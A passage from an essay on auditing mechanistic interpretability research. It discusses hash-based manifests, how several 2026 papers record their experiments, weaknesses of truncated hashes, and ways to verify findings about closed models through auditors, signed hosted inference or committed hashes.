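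*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on claims instead of files. It proposes a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and corrections, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would trace each claim back to the experiments, plots and assumptions behind it. If one of those turned out to be wrong, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

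Hashes would make that tracing more precise. If a publisher found an error in one dictionary, the software could find every claim whose manifest contains that dictionary's hash. If manifests listed only names, it would also flag claims that used later versions and miss claims that listed the dictionary under an alias.

Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology called MIAME, published in 2001. It set out the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others could interpret, reproduce and compare the results. The sample manifest would serve a similar purpose for interpretability, but nobody has yet tested whether its twenty fields are the right ones.

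### What papers published in 2026

Some recent papers already publish much of this information. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) probably comes closest to the sample manifest. It gives revision hashes for the model, tokenizer and dictionary, and its supplement records filenames and SHA-256 hashes. It also lists the twelve feature numbers used in a test of whether the model continues a sentence with "himself" or "herself".

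That paper also reports that a separate replay reproduced the saved reference and final outputs, including those from failed attempts, but that the original replay of one experiment didn't regenerate the intermediate steps of a search.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial data with known features. All the randomness comes from one published seed, so anyone can regenerate the data and check it against the published SHA-256 hashes. An exact match is realistic because the data comes from a random number generator rather than a language model.

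The paper is inconsistent about which saved dictionaries it provides. One paragraph includes the initial and final versions of all 200, but the next lists both versions for only five of the ten settings and just the final versions for a sixth. At 20 dictionaries per setting, the second list covers only 120 final versions. An auditor could check the repository to see which description is correct, and a manifest generated from the files would probably have prevented the discrepancy.

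Balogh published code, results, a provenance manifest and a list linking each result file to a table or figure, all in a fixed release. The release leaves out the activation caches and trained dictionaries, which the scripts recreate on first use. This is reasonable for Balogh's main results, which are averages over many features and three training seeds, but it wouldn't be enough for the deception claim, which depends on one numbered feature.

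Researchers can't always recover a missing record. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a study of how AI agents succeed at tasks, used three public models. Its saved configurations name the models but don't give a fixed revision for every one, though saving the revisions at the time would have taken one extra line per model. The paper therefore doesn't claim that others will get exactly the same weights.

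Conferences could encourage better record-keeping. One question on the checklist at the end of Delisle and Tan's paper is whether a paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, whether or not the code and data are available. Another is whether readers can access a new model or have a way to reproduce it. Neither question mentions hashes, so an author could reasonably answer "yes" after giving only a model's name.

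### Records that stay internal

For *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) kept detailed records but didn't release them. Their internal protocol fixes every model and dataset revision. They replayed 1,080 saved checkpoints from 540 training runs and checked that they had saved their predictions before 360 of those runs. Outsiders can't repeat these checks because the source code and protocol are private.

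The paper publishes the first 16 characters of the protocol's SHA-256 hash. If Xiao and Wilson release the protocol later, readers can check that it matches. But the hash appears in the same paper as the results, so it shows only that the protocol existed by the time of publication. To prove to outsiders that the predictions came first, they would have had to publish the hash before the training runs, for example in a public registry.

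Shortening the hash to 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits, also weakens it. Finding another file that matches a given 64-bit string takes about 2⁶⁴ tries, which is an enormous amount of computation. But a cheater could prepare two protocols in advance and vary them until their hashes started with the same 16 characters. That takes only about 2³² tries, or four billion, which a single GPU can do in minutes. There is no sign that Xiao and Wilson did this, and printing all 64 characters would have ruled it out.

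### Closed models

Developers also report interpretability findings about models that outsiders can't load, often in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. Lan and colleagues cite the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, as a practical example of model steering (changing a model's activations to influence its behavior). A reader can assess the reasoning in such a card but can't rerun the experiment.

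Suppose a system card contains the claim about feature 4127. The developer has three main ways to let others check it without releasing the model:

| Option | What others can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor access | An auditor can rerun the experiment and try new texts | Everyone else has to trust the auditor |
| Hosted inference | Users can submit texts and see the feature's strength | Whether the server runs the model in the system card |
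| Committed hash | Whether files released later match the original ones | Everything else, until the developer shows the files |

Auditor access gives the strongest evidence if the auditor can choose the test texts and publish negative results. Watching the developer run a prepared notebook would mostly show that the notebook works. The auditor's report should list the hashes of the model and dictionary so readers know which versions it covers.

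Hosted inference lets more people take part, but the developer could change the model behind the service. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif says one risk to AI users is that providers could substitute less capable models without notice. Sharif proposes that providers sign each output together with information about the model's origin, and link each signing key to a specific running copy of the model. For interpretability, the signed output could contain the text, the feature strengths and the dictionary's hash.

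A signature would let users prove what the server sent them, but they would still depend on the provider to label the model honestly. Users could also submit the fixed prompt from the system card and compare the strengths. A large difference would be strong evidence of a change, but a match on one well-known prompt would be weaker evidence, because the server could store the right answer. Users also couldn't run this check after the developer shuts down the model.

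A committed hash takes little effort to produce and reveals nothing about the weights, but hashing alone doesn't hide a value that has few possibilities. If the dictionary has 16,384 features and the developer publishes the hash of a feature number, anyone can hash all 16,384 numbers and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the number before hashing, then revealing both later.

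Commitments also allow selective disclosure. A developer could commit to 20 experiments and reveal only the three that worked. A single hash of the complete list of planned experiments would make this easier to notice, since the developer would have to reveal the whole list to prove that any entry was on it.

These options work well together. The developer could publish the manifest's hash in the system card, and an auditor could later confirm that the files behind it produced the reported result. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but the developer couldn't quietly replace the dictionary between publication and the audit.

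### Costs and limits

Recording most of the numerical fields takes little time away from research, even for a small team, because the program that trains the dictionary already has the values. A 32-bit dictionary with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B is about 300 MB, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a second. But hashing Gemma Scope's 17 PiB activation cache in a single stream at 1 GB per second would take more than seven months, so software that saves large activation caches should hash each file as it writes it.

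Signing can be automatic too. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalog when it publishes them. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's data science platform, on a prototype that signs models during a normal upload. If SAELens and Neuronpedia filled in and signed manifests the same way, researchers would mainly have to supply the test texts and the details of the labels. Those fields take effort, and a team exploring thousands of features can reasonably fill them in only for the few that appear in its conclusions.

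The formats are also still changing. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January and warned that some features might change before the final release. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the number of relationship types has grown from 59 to 76. SLSA originally had one scale with levels 1 to 4. Version 1.0 dropped the requirements for source code, and version 1.2 has a separate track for them, so "SLSA level 3" is ambiguous without a version number.

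This is a good reason to keep the manifest simple. A plain file with its own version number will stay readable, and a program can convert it to SPDX or another format when needed. To address the related worry that standards will restrict research, Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise or remove. The manifest is even less restrictive because it doesn't require any particular method. A researcher can use an unusual scaling factor as long as the file records it.

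The most serious limitation is that a correct record can describe a false claim. Feature 4127 might respond to dialogue in fiction rather than to deception, and the deceptive texts might contain more dialogue than the honest ones. Every hash would still match, every signature would be valid, and a rerun would give the same 70 and 5 texts. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor", and a page of verified hashes could easily have the same effect.

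File records alone probably wouldn't have settled one dispute, in which two peer-reviewed papers gave competing explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Someone had to examine the experiments and work out how they were related.

The manifest can narrow down a disagreement. Suppose an auditor reproduces the expected outputs and the original counts, then tries 100 new deceptive texts and finds the feature active in only 20. The files and settings are now unlikely to explain the low count, so the two sides can compare the old texts with the new ones and look for what the feature responds to.
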